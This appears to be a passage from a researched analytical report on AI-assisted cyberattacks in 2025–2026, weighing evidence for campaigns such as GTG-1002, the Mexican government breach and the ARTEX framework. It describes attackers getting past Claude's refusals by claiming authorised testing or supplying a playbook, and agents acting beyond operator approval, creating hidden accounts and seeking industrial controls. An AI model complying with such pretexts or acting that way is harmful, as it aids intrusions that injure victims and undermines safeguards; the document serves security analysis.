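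The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that legitimate testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. Its own software mostly connected Claude to them. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic finds the use of ordinary tools worrying because it suggests that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now run similar attacks. That may be true, but GTG-1002 is weak evidence for it, because the group had the skill to build its framework and the resources to run a private network that hid its traffic.

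Operators stepped in at a few important points to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that they would tell Claude to continue or stop, and sometimes ask whether it was sure. A good deal of the intrusion happened between these decisions, and operators did not approve every step that harmed a victim. In the database example, Claude created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results before the operator's review.

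### The dispute over the evidence

Many security researchers were unhappy with Anthropic's report, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own systems, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report held nothing defenders could act on. An offensive security specialist who goes by djnn complained in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* that outsiders could verify very little of the report. He asked which tools the group had used, what it had taken and who was at risk.

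*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that, because of this omission, an organisation cannot use the report to find out whether it was also a victim. The article contrasts the report with a warning about Chinese espionage from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers. A chemical manufacturer outside these agreements still could not use the indicators to search its logs for the group. Publishing indicators can show attackers what gave them away, which may be a reason for caution, but Klein told CyberScoop only that Anthropic had not wanted to share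 them with the general public.

Beaumont also doubted that the attack was new, since the techniques were off the shelf and defenders could already detect them. Daniel Card, another security professional, said that most organisations cannot get their passwords and updates right, and that attackers still defeat them with simple scripts. His point concerns priorities more than whether Anthropic's account is true.

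In his testimony, Graham largely concedes the point about techniques, which leaves scale as the main disagreement. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, welcomed the disclosure but noted that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had really accelerated and which standard tools could have done anyway. Hers is the most useful objection, because even a correct figure for Claude's share of the work would not answer it. If a conventional scanner could have done part of that work just as quickly, Claude helped the group less than the 80% to 90% figure suggests. Measuring how much it helped would require comparing the group's results with and without Claude.

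Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does benefit when its model looks powerful, and Meta also had an interest because it released open-weight models, but neither company's motives can establish whether the campaign happened.

The attribution to China rests on several kinds of evidence. Graham cited the infrastructure the group used to hide its traffic, its choice of targets and its habits, such as keeping to the Chinese working day, taking lunch breaks and observing Chinese holidays. Klein added that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and said there was further evidence he could not disclose. Working hours are weak evidence by themselves because other countries share China's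 time zone and an impostor could keep the same hours. The overlap in infrastructure would be more persuasive, but Anthropic's public report does not describe it.

The Grugq, a pseudonymous security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, also found the choice odd and suggested that the group had wanted to be caught, to show Washington what it could do. That doesn't fit well with the group's efforts to hide. Graham's simpler explanation was that American models were the best available. A Chinese embassy spokesman quoted by The Wall Street Journal said such attacks were hard to trace and accused Washington of using cybersecurity to smear China.

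### Which claims rest on Anthropic's word?

Official sources have repeated the story, but they add limited confirmation because they rely on Anthropic's account. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) took its description of the campaign from Anthropic's report when it wrote to invite the company to testify. MITRE ATT&CK attributes the attack to a "likely" China-linked actor, slightly more cautious wording than Anthropic's "high confidence". But its entry cites that report for every technique and classifies the group's methods without testing whether the account is right. Graham's testimony carries some weight because he gave it under oath, though he works for Anthropic.

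Other cases make the campaign more plausible but don't confirm it. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity reported that a different China-linked group, UTA0388, was using language models in its attacks, and published indicators. Volexity inferred this from outside, partly from nonsensical decisions that a human attacker would be unlikely to make. CyberScoop also mentions researchers at New York University who built a similar framework and automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Anthropic's September 2026 report adds later cases of misuse, but Anthropic is also the company that reported the campaign.

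In all these accounts, Anthropic is the source for the number of targets and successful intrusions, the share of work done by Claude, the number of human approvals and the link to China. A company gains little by admitting that spies got past its safeguards for up to two weeks, or that its model invented results, so those claims are easier to believe. The claims about autonomy and scale call for more caution, because they also advertise what Claude can do.

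Even one of the organisations that Anthropic notified could confirm from its own logs that the group had broken in. It probably could not tell how much of the work Claude did, because the logs record the commands that reached its machines, not whether a person or a model wrote them. To check that, an independent investigator would need Anthropic's records of what the operators asked for and what Claude did in response.

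## What have lone and unskilled attackers achieved with AI?

In 2026, attackers with far fewer resources than GTG-1002 also used AI to break into organisations. Outsiders found servers where three of them had left their own files, so the evidence doesn't come only from the company whose model they used. In a fourth case, a lone hacktivist attacked European political organisations, and Anthropic is again the source.

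### An amateur with a stolen copy of Claude

In June 2026, OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* described a break-in at a server owned by a friend of the researchers. The attacker was using the server to attack others, and the friend copied the attacker's working files before cleaning the machine. The files included logs of more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The logs contained the attacker's instructions, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning, so they show which decisions were the attacker's and which were the models'.

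The attacker had also stolen the copy of Claude, which belonged to a software developer who used it to design websites. Someone broke into the developer's machine on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later the whole installation was on a server the attacker controlled. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that he kept other people's copies of Claude in his archives, so he probably stole them routinely.

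He gave Claude very brief instructions, such as "recon this", and Claude would look for exposed services, identify possible flaws, write code to exploit them, check that it had access and collect data. The attack was semi-autonomous, since he picked the targets and left most of the rest to the agent. The files document break-ins at at least 14 companies.

The attacker's mistakes are better evidence of low skill than his vague instructions, which an expert in a hurry might also type. He asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name and location, and later confirmed his home internet address to it. An experienced criminal would be unlikely to do either. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

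OALABS counted nine policy-violation blocks from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from GPT-5.2-Codex. That is at most one block per hundred sessions, although the models' ordinary answers may have contained other objections. The attacker claimed to be running an authorised security test. When a model blocked him, he usually got through by repeating the claim and making the request sound less aggressive. Claude also blocked the researchers several times when they asked it to help build a tool for reading the logs.

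Most of the blocks came when the attacker tried to make money from stolen data. Claude wrote a report on each target he breached, with an estimate of what the data might be worth. In one session he presented his question as security research, and Claude ranked the victims by likely ransom in a report titled "Goldmine". According to Help Net Security, the models often flagged that selling stolen data was unlikely to be part of a legitimate test. He still got a list of options, including extortion and selling access to the victims' networks. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

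### The disputed breach of the Mexican government

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, announced in February 2026 that an unknown hacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that, according to Gambit, the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, government employees' passwords and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* lists the federal tax authority, the civil registry, some state governments and Monterrey's water utility among the victims.

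Some of the details have changed since then. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counted ten agencies and a financial institution as victims. By April, when Gambit published its technical report, Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* (2026) put the number at at least nine public bodies. The reported length of the campaign also grew from about one month to nearly two. Check Point Research (2026) describes a single operator, whereas Live Science describes a small group. Investigators often revise their findings, but the number of attackers matters if the case is to show what one person can do.

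Gambit's evidence about the AI is more detailed. Check Point Research says the investigators recovered files from the attacker's servers that recorded 1,088 instructions and 5,317 commands carried out by AI over 34 sessions. The AI ran about five commands per instruction, so the operator seems to have kept fairly close control. AI Era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an unofficial wiki, adds that the files contained more than 400 custom scripts and 20 exploits, each for a different publicly catalogued flaw.

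Claude at first refused when the hacker told it to act as an elite tester in a bug bounty, a scheme in which organisations pay people who report flaws. It objected more strongly when the hacker added rules about deleting logs. VentureBeat quotes its reply from Gambit's transcript: "In legitimate bug bounty, you don’t need to hide your actions." Claude was right to treat those rules as a warning sign, but its refusal did not prevent further attempts. The hacker stopped arguing and gave it a detailed playbook, which worked.

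Anthropic does not seem to dispute that someone misused Claude. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes press reports that the company investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The bans confirm the misuse but not how much data the hacker stole.

OpenAI said that its models had refused the hacker's requests, but Live Science reported that the attackers used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to breach the agencies. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attackers using several models, including Claude and GPT-4.1, to troubleshoot problems during their campaigns. The accounts from OpenAI and Live Science could both be true if GPT-4.1 refused openly hostile requests but answered ones that looked like ordinary technical questions.

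Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) notes the authorities' denial but still classifies the case as an incident with actual harm, relying on Gambit's report and expert analysis. That classification is reasonable for a database, but it adds no evidence. Both sides have an obvious interest in their own account, since government agencies would want to deny losing voters' and taxpayers' records and a security startup benefits from announcing a huge breach.

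Dragos, an industrial security company, also investigated the attack on the water utility. In a passage that AI Era quotes, it says Claude identified the importance of the utility's industrial control systems without being told and looked for a way to reach them from the office network. Dragos's findings support Gambit's account of an attack on the utility, but they aren't evidence about the tax records.

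"195 million records" is a safer description than "195 million people". Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the figure can't be a count of living residents. It may include companies, people who have died and duplicates. Even if the hacker took nothing else, 150 gigabytes would allow an average of about 770 bytes per record. Unless the files were compressed, that is enough for a name, an address and a tax number, but not for much of a tax history.

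It is also unclear how skilled the hacker was. Writing a detailed playbook for Claude takes some knowledge of hacking, unless the hacker copied it or had another model write it. The bans may not have ended the activity, since Unit 42 appears to connect the campaign to a group of attackers who were still active in June 2026.

### More than 600 firewalls with weak passwords

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic entering and leaving a network. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, concludes that the attacker was one person or a small group with low to medium technical skill, probably after money. Amazon's investigators found the attacker's unencrypted files, including AI-written attack plans,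 source code and victims' data, on a server that anyone could open.

The attacker looked for firewalls whose management login was exposed to the internet, then tried commonly reused passwords on accounts that required no second proof of identity. This did not require a flaw in the firewalls. Each device's settings contained more passwords, which sometimes gave access to the network behind it. There were fewer than 600 victims because some organisations had several devices compromised.

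AWS says the attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which it does not name. One wrote most of the tools and attack plans. The other gave extra advice when the attacker was stuck inside a particular network. The attacker once sent this second service a full map of a victim's internal network, with working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines. The AI mostly planned and programmed, so this campaign was closer to an assisted attack than the amateur's was. AWS does not mention either service refusing a request.

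The tools did their narrow job but failed in unusual conditions. The AI's commands were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan or debug an exploit that failed. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against victims that had installed the patches or closed the necessary connections, and describe one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". The attacker usually moved on to an easier target.

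The attacker still did serious damage at some organisations, stealing their complete databases of account credentials and targeting their backup servers. Criminals often target backups shortly before encrypting a victim's files for ransom, because a victim with working backups has less reason to pay. AWS does not report that the attacker encrypted anything or collected a ransom.

### A hacktivist and 42 political targets

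GTG-50029, the hacktivist who operated for a month using stolen API keys, is one French-speaking person. In the spring of 2026, this person used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. Anthropic counted 42 targets and says the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them.

The hacktivist found a search function exposed to the internet at a company that runs software for political campaigns. AI agents queried it repeatedly and copied about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. Other victims lost donor and membership lists, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and students' applications, some of them from children. Anthropic estimates the total at between 12 and 26 gigabytes. That is much less than in Mexico, but even a small file of people's political opinions can do them a lot of harm.

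The hacktivist also exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software. The exploit, which Claude helped develop, test and debug in a single session, worked on at least four sites. At one target, the hacktivist tampered with the backups so restoring them would have reinfected the site. At a media outlet, a hidden script collected details of thousands of readers' browsers while the hacktivist looked for the editors' logins.

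The hacktivist probably did the most harm by making the stolen data publicly searchable. With Claude's help, they built a search engine covering tens of millions of entries from earlier leaks and the new break-ins, including national health identifiers. Anonymous dark-web sites then let anyone search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. Anthropic says one person built the whole platform.

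Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI can turn a low-level hacktivist into an advanced threat, but it says little about what this person could do beforehand. The hacktivist built a custom scanner for exposed keys, directed groups of agents and had different models check each other's findings, which suggests a fairly competent programmer. Anthropic doesn't report any refusals. Its account includes indicators of compromise, unlike its public report on the 2025 spies.

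### What could these attackers not have done alone?

In the four cases, AI sometimes saved attackers time and sometimes let them do things they couldn't have done before. The new abilities matter more than the time saved for the claim that AI creates new attackers.

| Case | What AI probably added to the attacker's abilities | What it probably only made faster | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur with stolen Claude | Writing exploit code and choosing the next step | Scanning, and sorting stolen data | He may have been able to use ready-made exploits |
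| Mexican breach | Unclear | Writing scripts and analysing networks | Nobody has established the hacker's skill |
| Firewall campaign | Writing a large set of custom tools | Trying common passwords on exposed devices | Simple programs could have done much of the password guessing |
| GTG-50029 | Possibly the WordPress exploit | Building the search engine and copying records | The hacktivist was probably a capable programmer |

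The firewall campaign is the best evidence of AI helping an attacker do something they couldn't have done alone. The attacker failed whenever the plan stopped fitting the network, which makes the limits of their own skill fairly clear. Someone who can't debug an exploit would have struggled to write dozens of custom tools without AI. But although AI let the attacker try many more networks, it didn't make them much better at getting through a difficult one.

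Cisco's security research arm, Talos, found a similar split when it studied prompt logs that many attackers had left on computers. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), experienced hackers gained a good deal, for example by automating the search for zero-days, while novices built tools but struggled to get much further. The amateur who got into 14 companies may have done better because he let an agent run the attack as well as write the tools, or he may be one of a few novices who succeeded while many others failed.

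One example in the Cisco study falls between these extremes. A French-speaking hacker, whom the researchers took to be a novice or intermediate software developer, used AI to turn public information about a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords. It scanned 9,180 machines and collected passwords and source code from 54 systems, or about one in 170. At that success rate, an attacker working by hand might well give up before finding a victim, but automated attempts take almost no effort.

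Anthropic goes much further, saying that attackers like GTG-50029 ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier. AWS likewise says the firewall attacker reached a scale that would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. These judgments come from people who investigate attacks for a living, and I see no reason to dismiss them. But neither company measured what the same attacker could do without AI.

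A proper test would give people of similar skill the same practice networks and the same number of hours. One group would have an AI agent, and the other would have a search engine and the free tools that hackers already use. The test would measure scale by how many machines each group got into, and depth by how far they got inside the hardest network. A third group with an open-weight model would show how much of the advantage depended on Claude or Codex. OALABS thinks less restrictive models such as Kimi could probably have done the amateur's work. If so, stricter refusals by Anthropic and OpenAI would have hindered him less than one might hope.

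Even a good experiment would leave out the attackers who try AI and fail. The recovered logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and companies mostly publish notable cases. Anthropic says its case studies are not typical misuse. If a thousand amateurs had tried the same thing and only one had got into 14 companies, his success would look much less alarming than if half had managed it.

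### How much did weak security contribute?

The firewall attacker could not have succeeded without the victims' mistakes. A second login step and better passwords would have stopped most of the break-ins, and AWS recommends both. The 20 flaws in the Mexican case were already in public catalogues, so patches probably existed for most or all of them. GTG-50029's WordPress flaw was apparently a zero-day, meaning no patch was available.

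These cases arguably show more about bad security than about AI, since criminals were guessing passwords automatically long before language models existed. But badly protected networks have also existed for decades, so they can't by themselves explain a rise in attacks, if there has been one. Attackers still have to find each network, understand it and work out what is worth stealing. Anthropic argues that AI makes this work easy enough for attackers to bother with targets they would previously have ignored. A small company that relied on having little to attract attackers may therefore need better security than it did before.

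For the same reason, ordinary defences are more valuable, because an attacker who moves on from patched servers depends on finding enough unpatched ones. This might change as attackers get more capable agents, since an agent that can debug its own exploits would not get stuck where the firewall attacker did.

### Breaking in is easier than getting paid

None of the three attackers who seem to have wanted money is known to have made any. According to Expert Insights, the attacker in Mexico forged tax certificates, which someone might buy, but this doesn't prove that any were sold.

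Investigators might not see a payment, because a criminal can negotiate a ransom or sell stolen data without telling an AI agent. Still, the amateur spent a good deal of effort asking for ideas, which suggests that he didn't already know how to get paid. A criminal who sells stolen access needs buyers who trust him, and one who extorts a company has to convince it that he has its data and will keep his word. A newcomer lacks the reputation that would help with this, and a model can't give him one, although it can write the ransom note.

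Anthropic similarly says AI reduces the skill and labour an attack needs while leaving the potential payoff "largely unchanged". This could still lead to more attacks, since a criminal who puts little effort into each one can keep trying after many failures. Even when the attacker doesn't get paid, victims still have to clean their systems, replace passwords and tell customers what was stolen.

GTG-50029 did not need a buyer or a ransom, because an attacker who wants to expose political opponents only has to publish the stolen data, which is easy once they have it.

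## How are spies and organised criminals using AI agents?

Spies and established gangs already have skilled people, so they need a model to explain hacking less than an amateur does. AI mostly gives them extra labour. In 2024, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, attackers typically used AI for technical support, much as an office worker might. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, Google and the FBI were all describing agents that searched for flaws, broke into networks and copied data while people checked on them only occasionally.

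### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Most malware carries fixed instructions that antivirus software can learn to recognise. In 2025, Google's team found several malware families that, like HONESTCUE, get code or commands from a language model while running. One of them, PROMPTFLUX, has Gemini rewrite its source code so that security products won't recognise the new version. It was unfinished when Google found it in June. Its author had switched off the function that would have replaced the old code, and the program could not yet break into anything.

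APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, disguised as an image generator. In the background, the malware queried Qwen, an open-weight language model, for commands to collect documents and details of the victim's computer, and ran them without any check. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

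The AI probably added little here. The malware sent the model fixed requests, and a competent programmer could have written the same commands into the malware. Calling a model might make malware harder to recognise, but the malware stops working properly if someone cuts off its access to the model.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a more flexible example, PROMPTSPY, which is Android malware that the security company ESET first identified. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and the model returns the next place to tap or swipe. PROMPTSPY is a simple agent because its next action depends on what the screen shows. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store.

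In February 2026, Google still described attackers as only beginning to show interest in building agents, although GTG-1002 had already built an agent framework. The cases that Anthropic published that September suggest that attackers were by then using agents regularly.

### Russian spies whose agents rebuilt their malware

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's name for a Russian espionage operation against governments, diplomats and the defence industry, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

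Spies usually write their own malware and use it until security companies learn to recognise it. They then have to write something new, which takes time and money. GTG-20006 used agents for this work. Some agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware. If one did, other agents kept altering and rebuilding the malware until no product detected it. The new version then went to a server, ready for use.

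Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden of detection back onto defenders. But it says only that capable attackers can now outpace new detections "at least in theory", and it doesn't report how long a rebuild took or how often one worked. The loop mainly defeats products that recognise known files, because rewriting a program doesn't necessarily hide what it does when it runs, such as copying a whole mailbox at 3 a.m.

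The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including some it had only scouted or planned to attack. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the campaign as having "hit" more than 20, which is easy to misread as 20 break-ins. According to Anthropic, the group took mail from at least eight organisations and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

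Some of the attacks were indirect. The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then used their systems to try to infect the devices of guests it was interested in. Microsoft described the same method in July 2026, which gives this part of Anthropic's account some outside support.

People stayed involved mostly by adjusting the agents' written instructions. Anthropic also says that a human made each targeting decision, which makes the campaign semi-autonomous. A few parts needed no human involvement because scheduled jobs renewed stolen logins and copied files from victims' cloud storage.

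### A search for flaws that continued while its owners were away

GTG-10007 used agents for research as well as break-ins. Anthropic describes it as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates, and one of these was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic says the material they collected matched the priorities of state intelligence, but it does not say a government employed them.

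The group was looking for flaws in products that organisations buy to protect themselves, such as network security devices. Its agents examined a copy of a product's software, suggested where it might be vulnerable, wrote code to exploit those weaknesses and tested it on a copy in the group's own lab. If the test failed, the agents revised the code and tried again. Code that worked went into a private collection for later use.

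One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month. Some may not be real, because models can report flaws that don't exist, as GTG-1002's operators found. The evidence is better for the group's separate research on a major security product, in which it confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its lab. Anthropic does not name the product or say whether its maker has confirmed the flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported similar automation by APT45, a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked.

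GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations. It stole students' personal data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic says the operators did hands-on work only on victims inside China. If so, the agents may have retrieved the foreign records largely by themselves, though Anthropic does not say this explicitly.

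The most autonomous part of the operation was also one of the least harmful. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule, without human involvement, and downloaded material such as military contract postings from public websites. Another system summarised and scored the results in the style of intelligence reports. Intelligence agencies have long paid people to do this kind of reading, and the agents made it cheap enough for a group that included students.

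### One software company and 200 of its customers

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates wanted money. Several attacked software companies because a company that stores data for many customers can give a thief access to all of that data. Anthropic reports that one affiliate broke into such a company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work.

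That is roughly one set of tokens a minute, much slower than an ordinary script can copy a table of tokens once someone knows where the table is. The agents probably saved more time by working out how an unfamiliar company had arranged its systems than by copying the tokens. Anthropic says the affiliates often gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and may not have understood the networks they were stealing from.

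Some of the other break-ins were larger or faster. At another software company, an attacker used Claude to help extract data from thousands of customer organisations. A third intrusion went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The operators took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay.

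Most of these intrusions began with stolen logins. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Existing software can do this kind of search, and criminals did it before they had agents. AI was more useful afterwards, when the operator had a working key and needed to find out what it gave access to.

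ShinyHunters is also known for publishing stolen data when victims refuse to pay, so its affiliates had the reputation that the amateur in Addis Ababa lacked.

In several of the most serious compromises Anthropic found, a person directed every step, so the company warns against assuming that the most autonomous attacks are the most harmful.

### A zero-day that AI seems to have helped write

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had found the first zero-day exploit it believes someone developed with AI. Several established criminal groups were planning to use it in a mass attack. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. The attackers would still have needed working passwords.

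Google has "high confidence", based on the exploit's code, that a model helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The script contained long explanatory comments and help menus of the kind found in textbooks, which criminals rarely write for each other. It also included a severity score that nobody had assigned to the flaw. Models often invent such details, and a human author would have little reason to. Google does not believe the model was Gemini.

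The comments and the invented score are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google's better argument is based on the type of flaw, an exception the tool's developer had built in that contradicted the security check. Automated testing tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, and this code did not crash. Language models are fairly good at spotting where a program contradicts what its developer meant it to do, but experienced human reviewers are too, so some doubt remains.

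Google Threat Intelligence Group did not name the criminals, the tool or the model. It said its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the attackers' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably interfered too. SiliconANGLE called this the first confirmed case of its kind, while Axios's *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) says it "may be the first known case". Axios's wording fits the evidence better, because Google inferred the AI's role from the finished code and had no record of anyone using the model.

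### A credential theft campaign in under six hours

Google published its next case in September. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, attackers compromised a cloud resource, then planned, built and launched a large-scale campaign to steal logins, all in less than six hours. CyberInsider, a security news site, describes a financially motivated actor who combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and instructions for agents. The agents could scan targets, deal with failures and collect the logins.

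CyberInsider says Google's report draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, and on Google's own tracking of attackers and detections on its platforms. Investigators who work on a victim's systems can often reconstruct a timeline from the logs, so the six-hour figure is probably more reliable than an attacker's boast. It isn't clear whether AI also carried out the original break-in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says it did, but CyberInsider mentions AI only when describing what happened after the attacker got in.

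The attacker had written the agents' instructions in advance, and the six hours presumably doesn't include that work. Once an attacker has instructions that work, they can reuse them, so each new campaign might take only hours to set up. But a quick setup doesn't show how many of the stolen logins worked or what anyone did with them.

### From a published patch to an attack

On 16 November 2026, Google reported finding a system it calls exploit_agent, which continuously compared patched software with the old code and then launched attacks without human approval. Anyone can make this comparison once a software maker publishes a patch, but it used to be slow, skilled work. The changed lines often point to the flaw, which remains on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch.

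Google's researchers found the system on a server its operator had left open to the internet. Hindustan Times reports that the system used several language models, some of them running on the operator's own computers. It compared versions of popular website software to work out what each patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it at sites still running the old version. Finding an n-day this way gives a model much less to read than searching a whole program for a zero-day, which is one reason Google thinks attackers find AI particularly useful for n-days.

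The server also held stolen data, along with scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing back doors. One script removed back doors that rival hackers had left. Google inferred from the victim records that the operator was especially interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Google therefore had the attacker's software to examine, which is better evidence of automation than the style of a script. It has published much less about what the software achieved. Cybersecurity360, an Italian security site, notes that Google gave neither a verified list of victims nor a total of successful break-ins, so outsiders cannot tell how many French sites the operator breached. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google also did not explicitly connect any exploit written by exploit_agent to the stolen data. The operator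 could have stolen all of it with guessed passwords while the agents' exploits failed, although that seems unlikely because the operator kept the system running round the clock.

Google has not named the operator either. The system's configuration file contained comments in Russian, and Journal de l'Économie's *Un seuil important a été dépassé* reports that one line was an instruction to enter the access keys in the file, not in the chat. This suggests that a chatbot wrote the file for someone who reads Russian. It does not show where that person lives or whom they work for, and Cybersecurity360 warns against treating the comments as reliable evidence of origin.

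A campaign in August, where the evidence of AI use is weaker, shows how little time defenders may have. It exploited two flaws in PaperCut, software that offices use to manage printers, which together let an outsider run commands on the print server without a password. Hindustan Times reports that security researchers using AI produced working attacks within a day of the flaws becoming public. By the fourth day, an attacker was targeting hundreds of organisations. In at least one of them, the attacker went from initial access to control of the most powerful account on the network within minutes.

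GreyNoise, the security firm that studied the campaign, thinks the attacker probably used AI to write the exploit and pick the targets. Cybersecurity360 cautions that this is analysts' judgment, and that a fast exploit does not prove a model did every part of the work. Skilled people can also write an exploit in four days. The researchers' experiment shows that AI could have written the exploit in that time, which makes GreyNoise's explanation plausible but does not confirm it.

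Working at speed with AI agents also creates problems for attackers. Google says that agents left to run unchecked generate conspicuous traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code. Attackers have also had to deal with details that the models invented, and even with targets that did not exist. These problems give an organisation that watches its network a better chance of noticing an attack, but they do not help one that takes a week to install a patch.

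### The FBI's warning about a free attack framework

GTG-1002's operators had to build their own framework, but by 2026 attackers could download agent tools made for legitimate security testers. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected Chinese actor using two such tools, both freely available, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. Anthropic found several groups running a third tool, PentAGI, or versions of it.

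On 13 November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about another agent framework, ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 had published in July. An operator types in a target and an objective. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the framework divides the objective into smaller tasks, gives them to specialised agents and uses the results to decide what to try next. The operator can watch and step in through a dashboard. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek.

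The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* quotes the bureau's reasons, which include low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". The same pretext sometimes got attackers past Claude's refusals, but the Chinese models apparently showed no sign of refusing it.

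According to the FBI, the AI tool ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill attack several targets at once, and some intrusions took less than three hours from the choice of target to privileged access. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, a Vietnamese report, attributes the three-hour figure to Microsoft. In its alert, the FBI did not give a total number of victims or blame any government.

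News outlets have reported the damage inconsistently, usually because they confuse attempted break-ins with successful ones. In October, attackers compromised ConnectWise's cloud backup service, which gave them a route to its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that this enabled access to more than 2,250 customer environments. But the FBI's statement, as quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), refers only to "attempted authentication". iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, about 7% of the total. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with China.

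Reports also conflict on how many organisations were breached by Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike says has used ARTEX. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. iAfrica reports that it attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. Nine is the safer figure for confirmed break-ins.

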